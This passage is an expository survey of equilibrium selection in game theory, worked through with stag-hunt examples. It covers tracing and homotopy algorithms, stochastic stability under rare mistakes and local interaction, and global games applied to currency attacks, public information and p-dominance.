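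Van Damme ends his survey with a theorem that challenges any theory of this kind. Suppose we require that when some players have committed to their parts in a solution, the remaining parts form a solution of the game the other players still face. Henk Norde and colleagues proved in 1996 that for any equilibrium of any game, there is a larger game that contains the first one and has that equilibrium as its only outcome. The two hunters, with the same payoffs between them, would choose stag in one such larger game and hare in another. A theory that meets the requirement must therefore accept both as solutions of the stag hunt. Harsanyi and Selten avoid this result by imposing the requirement only on cells, but anyone who finds the general version compelling must give up selecting a unique equilibrium.

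### Computing an equilibrium by following a path

Tracing has also been used to compute equilibria. It is a homotopy method, which starts from an easy problem, changes it continuously into a hard one, and follows the solution as the problem changes. *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) surveys such algorithms, including three that compute the equilibrium Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects. One handles two-player games, and the other two handle any number of players.

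Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium at the end of the linear tracing path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. This means that in the worst case it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. They also constructed homotopy paths that reverse direction exponentially many times. Reversals are awkward for van Damme's interpretation of t, because players would have to repeatedly lose and regain confidence in the solution. If finding the rational solution can take an astronomical number of steps, it's also hard to see how real players could coordinate by working it out.

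Many practical problems are much easier. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* (Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) extends the logarithmic version to stochastic games, in which the players' actions also affect which game they face next. The method is guaranteed to converge for every finite stochastic game in which players discount future payoffs. The free software package sGameSolver includes it alongside a method based on quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Harsanyi and Selten designed the tracing procedure to select one equilibrium, but users can find several equilibria of the same game by changing the priors. The package's documentation recommends logarithmic tracing for this purpose, though it describes the quantal response method as more robust.

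Some paths of this kind do not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In Harsanyi and Selten's version, the logarithmic term shrinks to nothing and only resolves ties. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, studied a path on which the term initially outweighs the payoffs and gradually loses influence. In their games, players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. With two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. Suppose one action gives the two players 16 and 1, and the other gives them 5 each. The sums of square roots are 5 and about 4.47, so the path leads to the first action. The products of the deviation losses are 16 and 25, so the second action is risk-dominant.

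Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a path of quantal response equilibria to rate 17 language models. In their three-player game, one player chooses a prompt from a set of 500, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. The king and the rebel each do well when a judge prefers their model's answer, and the prompt player does well when the judge sees a clear difference between the answers. A model's rating is the change in the king's payoff from switching to that model while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies. The ratings therefore depend on which equilibrium one selects, and the game has at least 80 in unmixed strategies alone.

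The path started from near-random choice and led to one mixed equilibrium. Liu and colleagues then computed 127 others. They supposed that each player began with equal belief in all 128 and gradually shifted towards those with higher payoffs, given what the others might be playing. The equilibrium from the path gave the players the highest total expected payoff in this test, so Liu and colleagues called it risk-dominant. The test captures the idea of safety when players fail to coordinate, but Harsanyi and Selten's definition instead compares equilibria in pairs by tracing. The test also covers only the mixed equilibria that Liu and colleagues computed.

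Liu and colleagues also had to deal with duplicated actions. In the stag hunt, a path that starts with equal probabilities for all listed actions leads to hare. Listing "hunt stag" three times raises the starting probability of stag to 3/4, above the 2/3 threshold, so the path leads to stag instead. They prevented this by choosing a starting point that counts identical actions as one. To test the correction, they added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to disadvantage Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model fell sharply under Elo, a rating system from chess that reflects average results, but stayed first in the equilibrium ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the experiment is better evidence that the method resists duplication than that the model deserved first place.

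## Stochastic stability: adaptation with rare mistakes selects in the long run

Harsanyi and Selten's players work out the solution before anyone acts. In evolutionary models, members of a population respond to what others have recently done, occasionally make mistakes, and never think about which equilibrium to select. If mistakes are rare, the population still typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where everyone hunts hare.

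Without mistakes, a village's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches, and the village then stays there. Biologists had already defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that a small group of newcomers playing something else cannot displace. Both actions in the stag hunt are evolutionarily stable. For example, if 5 percent of a stag-hunting village switches to hare, the hare hunters average 2.95 while the stag hunters average 3.8.

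The biologists' test is for a single disturbance, after which the population has time to recover. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) studied disturbances that never stop. Several can coincide and push the population out of an equilibrium that would survive any one of them. This will happen eventually, however rare it is, and it happens more often at some equilibria than at others. Foster and Young defined a new kind of stability for this case: a state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not fall to zero as random mistakes become vanishingly rare.

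### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyses a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, but mutations can occur in every period. A mutation can be a slip, a deliberate experiment or the arrival of someone who doesn't know the local custom.

Suppose a village of ten hunters plays the stag hunt round after round. Each hunter chooses the best response to the whole village's average play in the last round, including their own. With probability ε, a hunter makes a mistake and takes the other action. The state of the village is the number who hunted stag in the last round. Stag is the best response if at least two thirds did, which means seven or more.

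If everyone hunts hare, seven hunters must therefore make a mistake in the same round before the village switches to stag. If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes are enough to switch it to hare. There are 120 ways to pick seven hunters out of ten and 210 ways to pick four, so for small ε the chance of a switch in any round is about 120ε⁷ from hare to stag and 210ε⁴ from stag to hare. Over a long period the village must switch in each direction equally often, so

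(share of time at stag) × 210ε⁴ = (share of time at hare) × 120ε⁷.

The odds of finding the village at stag are therefore about (4/7)ε³, which goes to zero as mistakes become rarer. Only "all hunt hare" is stochastically stable. The exact binomial probabilities give these figures:

| Chance of a mistake | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare | Long-run odds, stag to hare |
|---|---|---|---|
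| 10% | 78 rounds | 110,000 rounds | 1 to 1,400 |
| 5% | 970 rounds | 12 million rounds | 1 to 12,500 |
| 1% | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds | 1 to 1.7 million |

The number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium depends on the size of its basin of attraction, which is why the result agrees with risk dominance. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that fewer than half the population has to change to establish the risk-dominant action, while more than half has to change to overturn it. The agreement holds in any symmetric two-by-two coordination game if the population is large enough. The hunters' preference for 4 over 2 doesn't matter because it doesn't affect the 2/3 threshold. However, in some models where people copy whoever earns the most, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected instead.

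Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result with players who know less. Each round, the players come from a large population, and each sees only a sample of what others did in recent rounds. The state is now the record of recent play. Suppose hunters see five past choices by people in the other hunter's role. They hunt stag if at least four of the five were stag, because three of five is less than two thirds. When the record shows only stag, two mistakes can be enough to start a move to hare, because a run of later hunters may see both. When the record shows only hare, a move to stag takes four mistakes. These numbers depend on the sample size, so they don't change with the village's population.

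### More than two equilibria

With two equilibria, it is enough to compare two numbers. With more, the population can travel between them by different routes, and the analyst has to keep track of all of these. Suppose the ten hunters can also go after boar, and each hunter's payoff is as follows:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts boar | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
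| **Boar** | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

The payoffs for stag and hare are unchanged, and "all hunt boar" is a third strict equilibrium. The resistance from one equilibrium to another is the smallest number of simultaneous mistakes that can move the population from the first to the second. It is still 7 from hare to stag and 4 from stag to hare, but only 3 from hare to boar and 3 from boar to stag. The reverse resistances are 8 from boar to hare and at least 6 from stag to boar.

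Young's method is to draw a tree for each equilibrium. The tree has one arrow leaving every other equilibrium, and following the arrows from anywhere must lead to the chosen one. Its cost is the sum of the resistances along its arrows. The equilibrium with the cheapest tree is stochastically stable, and if there is a tie for cheapest, all the tied equilibria are. The cheapest trees here are

- for stag: hare → boar → stag, with a cost of 3 + 3 = 6
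- for hare: boar → stag → hare, with a cost of 3 + 4 = 7
- for boar: stag → hare → boar, with a cost of 4 + 3 = 7.

So once boar is available, the village spends most of its time hunting stag, even though hare still risk-dominates stag when the two are compared directly. The rule for two actions extends to games with more actions, but in a weaker form. An action is stochastically stable in a large enough population if it is the only best response whenever at least half the others take it. None of the three actions here has this property.

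Drawing trees soon becomes impractical. The minimum-effort game has seven equilibria, and each has 16,807 possible trees. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a test that often makes drawing them unnecessary. The radius of an equilibrium is the number of mistakes needed to leave its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number needed to reach that basin from the worst possible starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, because it is harder to leave than to reach. In the original game with ten hunters, hare is stochastically stable because it has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4.

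In the game with boar, stag has a radius of 4 and a coradius of 6, since the route from hare with the fewest mistakes takes 3 to reach boar and another 3 to reach stag. The simple test is therefore inconclusive. But the six mistakes don't have to coincide. After the first three, the village can hunt boar for years before the next three occur. Ellison's modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of every equilibrium the route passes through. Boar has a radius of 3, so the modified coradius of stag is 6 − 3 = 3. Stag passes the modified test because its radius of 4 is larger.

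The modified coradius also limits the average time to reach the equilibrium, which grows no faster than 1/ε raised to that power as ε shrinks. If hunters make mistakes 5 percent of the time and are equally likely to slip into either of the other two actions, the village gets from hare to stag in about 1,200 rounds, compared with 12 million without boar. Ellison gives the example of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat, which happens much faster if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive.

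Weidenholzer describes an argument by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong that adding a suitable dominated action, which nobody would choose on purpose, can make any strict equilibrium the stochastically stable one. Suppose a hunter can also set fire to the forest. The arsonist gets −60 whatever the other hunter does, while a stag hunter paired with an arsonist gets −20 and a hare hunter gets −40. Starting a fire is worse than both other actions in every case. But if one hunter in a hare village does it by mistake, the average payoff becomes −2 for stag and −2.2 for hare, so everyone switches to stag. Going back still takes four mistakes, so stag is now stochastically stable.

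This is a serious weakness in a theory that relies on counting mistakes. Uniform errors make arson as likely as hunting the wrong animal, which it surely isn't in practice. If the likelihood of a mistake instead depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it, the counts change, and the selected equilibrium can change too.

### How long is the long run?

The most common objection to stochastic stability is that the long run may never arrive. With ten hunters who hunt every day and make mistakes 5 percent of the time, a village that hunts stag switches to hare after about two years and eight months on average. Switching back takes about 33,000 years. With 100 hunters, even the easier switch, from stag to hare, needs 34 mistakes on the same day. The average wait is about 8 × 10¹⁸ days, more than a million times the age of the universe. If that village starts out hunting stag, the model's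 long-run prediction is useless for forecasting what the hunters will do.

The wait grows so fast because the required number of mistakes is a fixed share of the population, and those mistakes must all happen at once. Making mistakes rarer gives a sharper prediction but a longer wait. Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem. In an example Weidenholzer takes from their paper, so many people use QWERTY keyboards that independent mistakes would not replace the layout within any reasonable time, even if a better one exists.

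### Neighbours

The wait can be much shorter if people respond to their neighbours instead of the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces act much faster when interaction is local. In his best-known case, the players are arranged around a circle.

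Suppose the hunters are arranged in a circle, each hunts only with the neighbour on either side, and they reconsider at random moments. A hunter now hunts stag only if both neighbours do, since one out of two is less than two thirds. If one hunter in a village that hunts stag takes up hare by mistake, both neighbours have a reason to follow. They may do so before the first hunter changes back, and then their own neighbours have a reason to follow too. Two adjacent hare hunters each give the other a reason to continue, so the group grows at both ends until it covers the circle.

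So it takes one mistake to go from stag to hare, whether the village has 100 hunters or a million. The opposite switch requires breaking up every pair of adjacent hare hunters, which takes 50 mistakes with 100 hunters. When everyone responded to the whole village, the two switches took 34 and 67 mistakes. Hare is stochastically stable in both settings, but on the circle the wait to reach it grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε³⁴ as mistakes become rarer. If each hunter has k neighbours on either side, Weidenholzer shows that k adjacent mistakes are enough, and the wait grows no faster than 1/εᵏ. In a large village, many patches of hare hunters also start and grow at the same time.

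Local interaction also greatly weakens the arson example. A fire drives the arsonist's two neighbours to hunt stag, and the arsonist may join them, but this small group is surrounded by hare hunters, so its members switch back to hare. The whole village would switch to stag only if there were fires all around the circle.

Selection doesn't require mistakes if the hunters move about. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, describes populations spread along a line, where people learn from local experience and wander at random. Where a region of stag hunters borders a region of hare hunters, the boundary moves like a wave. In symmetric two-by-two games the risk-dominant action always advances, so hare hunters would gradually take over the stag hunters' land. The initial patch of hare hunters must be large enough, though, or the wandering disperses it before it can grow.

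The shape of the network matters as much as the number of neighbours. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, summarise a study by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi in which tight local clusters speed up selection and long-distance links slow it down. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest through well-connected networks, because a single contact can pass on an infection. A hunter with many scattered contacts benefits from switching to hare only after several of them hunt hare.

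Some experimental evidence supports the importance of neighbours. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people who played a three-player coordination game in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

### Mistakes that are not so rare

Kreindler and Young found that selection can also be fast when everyone responds to the whole population, if mistakes are fairly common. They dropped the assumption that ε is close to zero, and used a rule under which people make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. They measured noise by the initial error rate, the chance that someone tries the new action when nobody else has. The wait for selection grows exponentially with population size if this rate is below a critical value, but stays within a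 limit that doesn't depend on size if the rate is above it. Selection is fast at any error rate above about 12 percent, however small the new action's advantage, and a lower rate is enough when the advantage is larger.

In the stag hunt, hare has a large advantage in this sense, because a hunter who deserts hare alone loses 2, while one who deserts stag alone loses 1. Kreindler and Young's formula gives a critical error rate of about 4.3 percent. At an error rate of 3 percent, a large village that starts with stag settles at about 5 percent hunting hare and stays there for an extremely long time. At 5 percent, most of the village hunts hare after hunters have reconsidered an average of about 13 times, and 90 percent do after about 15. Across the cases they studied, Kreindler and Young report waits of 20 to 50 periods when the error rate is about 5 percent, close to Ellison's results for local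 interaction.

This works because the more people hunt hare, the less anyone loses by joining them, so still more people do. If the error rate stayed at 5 percent however much people lost by a mistake, a large stag village would always have about 5 percent hare hunters, far below the third it needs to switch. The reply therefore meets the objection only if people make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. Kreindler and Young also show that the result can hold without mistakes, because the same rule describes a large population whose members always choose what is best for them but differ in how much they like each action.

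Limited information can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young recount a result by William Sandholm about players who respond to small random samples. A hunter who looks at two others hunts stag only if both of them did. If 5 percent of a large village hunts hare and everyone reconsiders each round, the share rises to 10 percent, then 19, 34, 56, 81 and 96. If the hunters had perfect information about the village, they would all return to stag after the first round. Engineers can use noise too. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022) proved in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* that adding some noise to a simple decentralised rule can quickly produce efficient coordination when a problem has a single best outcome.

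### When history still decides

All these mechanisms shorten the wait for a village to move from stag to hare, but not from hare to stag. On the circle, the number of mistakes needed to leave hare grows in proportion to the population, and in Sandholm's example a small group of stag hunters shrinks every round. A large village that already hunts hare will therefore keep doing so for any period that matters, unless something other than independent mistakes moves it to stag.

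Which equilibrium to expect in a village that hunts stag depends on how its members learn. The village's history determines the outcome when the population is large, people respond to accurate information about everyone's behaviour, and mistakes are either rare or no more common when they reduce a person's payoff by less. Sandholm gives the general reason in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Over a limited period, chance largely averages out in a large population, and behaviour closely follows the path that an equation without randomness would predict. That path leads to the equilibrium whose basin of attraction contains the starting point.

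The same reasoning applies to Myerson's friendly and aggressive islands. If thousands of islanders meet at random and everyone knows how common friendliness is, the friendly island can keep its custom for longer than anyone could observe. If islanders deal only with their neighbors, a few aggressive households could end the friendly custom within a generation, while the aggressive island would stay as it is.

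## Global games: slightly noisy private information leaves one equilibrium

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs only through a slightly noisy private signal. The players make no mistakes, unlike the hunters in the evolutionary models, who know the payoffs but sometimes choose wrongly. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in two-by-two games, as the noise vanishes, iterated dominance forces both players to choose the risk-dominant action. The players don't need to share a history or expect an equilibrium.

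If that is right, the stag hunt may only seem to have several equilibria. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that multiplicity in many economic models is an artefact of assuming, for convenience, that the payoffs are common knowledge and that in equilibrium everyone is certain what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let everyone's beliefs shift in unison from one equilibrium to another. Neither assumption holds once players have slightly noisy private information about the payoffs.

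### Contagion from the extremes

In van Damme's family of stag hunts, hare gives x if both hunt it and x + 1 if only one does. Suppose now that the hunters don't know x exactly. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag's expected payoff is 3p − x higher than hare's. Stag is therefore better whatever the partner does when x is below 0, and hare is when x is above 3. In between, the better choice depends on p.

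Let x be equally likely to take any value in a range that extends well beyond 0 and 3. Carlsson and van Damme suggest thinking of x as a measure of how many hares are in the forest. Each hunter looks around and estimates x with an independent error that is equally likely to take any value between -0.1 and 0.1.

A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts hare. If Ann's estimate is exactly 3, Bob's is as likely to be above hers as below it, so he hunts hare with probability at least 1/2. Even if he hunts stag whenever his estimate is below 3, Ann's expected payoff from stag is lower than from hare by 3 − 3/2 = 3/2. She therefore hunts hare at 3, and also at estimates slightly below 3. Bob can work this out, so he has reason to hunt hare at slightly lower estimates still. The cutoff above which both must hunt hare falls from 3 to 2.86, then 2.74, 2.64 and so on.

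The cutoff keeps falling as long as a hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, and who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, prefers hare. At a cutoff of k, stag is better for this hunter by 3/2 − k, so the cutoff stops falling at 3/2. The same argument works upwards from 0. A hunter with an estimate of 0 knows that the partner hunts stag with probability at least 1/2, so stag is better by at least 3/2, and the region where both must hunt stag grows until it also reaches 3/2. The only plan left is to hunt stag if the estimate is below 3/2 and hare if it is above. In the original game x is 2, so both estimates are at least 1.9 and both hunters hunt hare.

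The cutoff stays at 3/2 even if the hunters can measure x to within a millionth. It is also the value of x at which the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses changes from stag to hare. Carlsson and van Damme report that in two-by-two games the result depends very little on the players' prior beliefs, the distribution of the errors or which payoffs are uncertain. But the players must consider it possible for either action to be dominant. The uncertain value must also be the same for both players, since both equilibria can survive if the value of hares is independent for each hunter.

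Ann's information about x is very good, but the noise prevents x from being common knowledge. With an estimate of 2, she knows that x is at most 2.1. Bob's estimate could be as high as 2.2, so for all she knows, he thinks x might be 2.3. He might think that she thinks it might be 2.5, and at the sixth step of this reasoning the figure passes 3. Above 3, hares are so plentiful that nobody would hunt stag, and this possibility affects what Ann does even though she is certain that x is lower.

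Colman's objection to even odds is weaker here. Only a hunter exactly at the cutoff assigns even odds to the other's choice, and those odds follow from what that hunter knows. At x = 2, for example, each hunter is certain that the other will hunt hare.

One weakness of the argument is that it requires a lot of reasoning. With errors of up to 0.1, it takes 14 rounds after the first to show that a hunter with an estimate of 2 should hunt hare. With errors of up to 0.01 it takes about 130, so hunters who know the payoffs more precisely need a longer chain of reasoning. Carlsson and van Damme concede that Rousseau's hunters, who gave no thought to the next day and would chase any hare that came within reach, were far less rational than this.

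### Why every number of companions is equally likely

With more than two hunters, the even odds become a uniform distribution over the number of others who hunt stag. Suppose n hunters each hunt stag when their own estimate of x is below a cutoff, and Ann's estimate is exactly at the cutoff. The others who hunt stag are those with lower estimates than hers. Since everyone is estimating the same x, these are the hunters with lower errors. If every x was equally likely beforehand, Ann learns nothing from her estimate about whether her own error is high or low, so it is equally likely to be the lowest of the n errors, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. She therefore gives probability 1/n to each possible number of others hunting stag, from 0 to n − 1.

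Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, derive the same result for a very large population, where a player at the cutoff thinks the share of others choosing a given action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The size of the noise cancels out of the calculation because, as the errors shrink, the players' signals move closer together at the same rate as the range of payoffs each player considers possible narrows. Uncertainty about the payoffs disappears, but a player at the cutoff remains as uncertain as before about what the others will do.

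This belief discourages players from joining projects that need everyone. In the n-player stag hunt that van Damme and Carlsson study, hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the others do. If the stag is worth 4 to each hunter when all n take part and nothing otherwise, a hunter at the cutoff expects 4/n from hunting stag. Two hunters will hunt stag if the hare is worth less than 2, and ten will do so only if it is worth less than 0.4.

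Morris and Shin apply the result to a puzzle that the economist Lawrence Summers posed to an audience in 2000. In the puzzle, everyone has lent him $10 and will earn $1 if he stays solvent. Those who withdraw now neither gain nor lose, and those who stay lose their $10 if he goes bankrupt. He can survive as long as no more than a third of them withdraw. Summers thought that staying was the much more robust equilibrium. But staying is worthwhile only if his chance of survival is at least 10/11. An investor who thinks the share of investors who stay is equally likely to be anything from none to all puts the chance that at least two thirds stay at 1/3, so they all withdraw. They would stay only if he could survive withdrawals by at least 10/11 of them.

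Games with more than two actions are harder because the contagion may never settle. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, studies two-player games with strategic complements and builds on Veiel's result that certain cycles prevent a unique outcome. In such a cycle, the players take turns making profitable switches and end up where they started. Golden proves that no cycle exists if each player's payoff is the product of a number for their own action and a number for the opponent's. The opponent's choice can then magnify the payoff differences between a player's actions or reverse their ranking, but it can't change the ranking in any other way. Without this restriction, a cycle of six switches is possible when each player has three actions, though no cycle is possible when each has two, as in the stag hunt.

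### Currency attacks and the threshold 1 − c

The best-known application is to currency crises. A government that fixes its exchange rate above the market level may have to abandon this peg if enough speculators attack the currency by selling it, so each speculator wants to attack if the others will. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) divides economies into three zones. The government of a very weak economy abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. In a very strong economy, the currency would fall so little that even a successful attack wouldn't cover its transaction costs. Between these zones the currency is "ripe for attack", and if speculators have perfect information, both an attack and no attack are equilibria.

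Earlier models in which a currency crisis was one of several equilibria couldn't explain its timing. By most accounts, the European exchange rate system was ripe for attack for at least two years before it broke down in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Morris and Shin proved that if each speculator observes the economy's strength with a small private error, there is a single critical level of strength. In any equilibrium, the government abandons the peg if the economy is below that level and keeps it if the economy is above it.

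A simpler model, the regime-change game, gives a formula for the critical strength. Let θ be the strength of the economy, and suppose the peg collapses if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. An attack costs c, between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg collapses. The speculators start with a flat prior, meaning they consider all values of θ equally likely. Each then sees their own noisy signal of θ and attacks if it is below a cutoff. A stronger economy produces fewer low signals and so fewer attackers. The peg therefore collapses if θ is at most some critical strength θ\*, at which the share attacking is exactly θ\*.

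A speculator whose signal is exactly at the cutoff considers every share of attackers from 0 to 1 equally likely. The attack succeeds if the share is at least θ\*, which has probability 1 − θ\*. This speculator must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so

1 − θ\* = c, and therefore θ\* = 1 − c.

If an attack costs 0.3, the peg collapses when the economy's strength is at most 0.7. When the noise is small, nearly everyone attacks an economy of strength 0.6, but almost no one attacks one of strength 0.8, even though a joint attack would break its peg.

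With a unique equilibrium, an economist can work out what a policy would do. Raising the cost of an attack from 0.3 to 0.4 saves the pegs of economies with strengths between 0.6 and 0.7. Giving speculators more money has the opposite effect. If their combined wealth is W, and the peg collapses when W times the share attacking is at least θ, the same steps give a critical strength of W(1 − c). When several equilibria are possible, these changes only move the borders of the range of strengths in which the peg could either survive or collapse.

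A unique prediction is also easier to compare with data. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) turns the model into a statistical model of coups d'état, separating how much citizens want to overthrow a government from how feasible that is. It relies on the unique cutoff to give each set of parameters one predicted outcome.

### When public information restores the other equilibria

Based on their model, Morris and Shin also recommend public announcements that reach all speculators at once. A crisis can start even when everyone knows that the economy is sound, if not everyone knows that the others know it. They think the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size.

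An announcement may not be enough to prevent an attack, though. Suppose the announcement makes it common knowledge that the peg would survive if nobody attacked. Attacking is then no longer dominant for anyone, and "nobody attacks" becomes an equilibrium however strong or weak the economy is. But attacking whenever the economy's strength is below 1 − c is still an equilibrium too.

More generally, uniqueness depends on how precise the shared information is compared with the private information. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ be the precision of what everyone knows in common about θ, and β the precision of each private signal. With normally distributed noise, Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, show that the regime-change game has only one equilibrium in which all speculators use the same cutoff if

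τ < √(2πβ).

If the public information has a standard deviation of 0.2, the condition holds when the private signals have a standard deviation below about 0.1. If the public standard deviation falls to 0.1, the private one must be below 0.025. So when public information becomes twice as accurate, private information must become four times as accurate for the condition to hold.

If the condition fails, the predictions can differ widely. Suppose an attack costs 0.5 and the public information points to a strength of 0.5. With a public standard deviation of 0.2 and a private one of 0.05, the only critical strength is 0.5. If the private standard deviation is also 0.2, there are three equilibria, with critical strengths of about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. Among the economies where an attack could succeed, speculators attack almost none in the first equilibrium and almost all in the third.

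Public information has so much influence because speculators learn from it about each other as well as about the economy. Morris and Shin therefore predict that public signals will have a disproportionate effect on outcomes, even after controlling for the true state of the economy.

In a financial market it's hard to keep information private. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, add an asset whose price everyone can see. Traders act on their private signals, so the price reveals part of what they know and becomes a public signal, which improves as private information does. They found that several equilibria always exist when private noise is small, whereas without the price there is only one.

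If the price is exactly as precise as each private signal, the precision condition for a unique equilibrium holds only when both have a standard deviation above about 0.4. Improving everyone's information beyond that point brings back the multiple equilibria that private noise was supposed to remove. Even when only one equilibrium exists, less private noise makes it more sensitive to shocks unrelated to the economy.

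Government policy can have the same effect. In *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006), a policymaker can take a costly measure to defend the status quo before the speculators act. The measure isn't worth its cost if the economy is very strong or very weak, so taking it reveals that the economy is in between. Speculators can coordinate on different responses to this news, and the best policy depends on which response the policymaker expects. The paper shows that this can happen even if each speculator sees the policy with a private error.

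Past outcomes are another source of shared information. In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan let speculators learn and act over many periods. They found that several equilibria can exist under assumptions that guarantee only one when there is a single period. For example, when a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it isn't one of the weakest. Like the government's announcement, this can rule out the cases where attacking is dominant.

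A public signal can restore multiple equilibria only if it carries information about the economy. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) proved that in the original model the equilibrium stays unique even if speculators can see sunspots, the economists' name for random events that have no bearing on payoffs. A model with several equilibria can still make useful predictions, and *Coordination and Policy Traps* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) lists some. The probability of devaluation always moves in one direction as the economy gets stronger, and policymakers defend the currency only when the economy's strength falls in a small intermediate range. That range shrinks as the market's information improves.

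These replies preserve part of the theory's usefulness, but not its claim that a little noise leaves a single equilibrium. That claim is most convincing when people have accurate private information and little shared information, as two hunters scanning different parts of a forest might. Conditions are nearly the opposite in a currency market where everyone sees the price and the central bank makes frequent public statements.

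Multiplicity can also return without any public signal. Lukyanov and Yosifov add a large investor who wants the peg to survive and can secretly pay to help defend it. The investor steps in only when the economy seems neither safe nor hopeless. If speculators are cautious, the investor's money decides the outcome over a wider range of economies. This gives the investor more reason to use it, which in turn gives speculators more reason to be cautious. One example, with an almost flat prior and an attack cost of 0.919, has three equilibria of this cutoff type. Without the investor's help, the peg would collapse at strengths up to about 0.004 in the first, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third, where the investor never acts. If the defence cost the investor about 30 percent more, it would never be worthwhile, and only the third equilibrium would remain.

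### p-dominance and beliefs about beliefs

Whether doubt can spread from a few players to all of them depends on how sure each player must be that the others will play their parts in an equilibrium before playing their own. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced a measure of this in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever they believe with probability at least p that the others will play theirs. A smaller p means the equilibrium can withstand more doubt. In the stag hunt, "both hunt stag" is p-dominant for p of 2/3 or more, and "both hunt hare" for p of 1/3 or more.

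Shin and colleagues compare the smallest such p with the belief potential of the players' information, which roughly measures how strongly doubt can spread through players' beliefs about each other. If p is below the belief potential, that equilibrium is the only one left. In the hunters' game, a hunter whose noisy estimate is exactly at a cutoff gives probability 1/2 to the other's estimate being on the far side, so an action can spread if it needs a probability below 1/2. Hare needs 1 − x/3 and stag needs x/3, so the cutoff is again 3/2. The method also applies to games with more than two actions and to some in which no action is dominant.

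*Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) illustrates the spread of doubt with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, whose payoffs have the same 2/3 threshold as the stag hunt. Suppose Bob sends Ann a message, she automatically confirms it, he confirms her confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost. The payoffs are those of the stag hunt, except that if Ann has received exactly 50 messages, she hunts hare whatever Bob does. The chance that she receives exactly 50 is less than six in a million.

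If Bob has received 49 messages, either his reply got lost and Ann also has 49, or Ann received it, so she has 50, and her own reply got lost. The second case has probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Hare is the best response if the other hunts it with probability above 1/3, so Bob hunts hare. If Ann has received 49, she also gives probability 0.47 to Bob having 49, so she hunts hare too. The argument continues down to zero messages, and a similar one runs upwards from 50. In the only equilibrium, both always hunt hare.

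Stag hunting can't spread in this way. If Ann instead hunted stag after exactly 50 messages, whatever Bob did, Bob would give this case a probability of at most 0.53, and he needs 2/3 to hunt stag himself. Both hunters could therefore still hunt hare in every other case.

The hunters need something close to common knowledge to sustain the stag equilibrium. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. If the hunters have common 2/3-belief that the payoffs are those of the stag hunt, there is an equilibrium in which they hunt stag. A precise public signal can create such a belief, but private estimates may not, however accurate they are.

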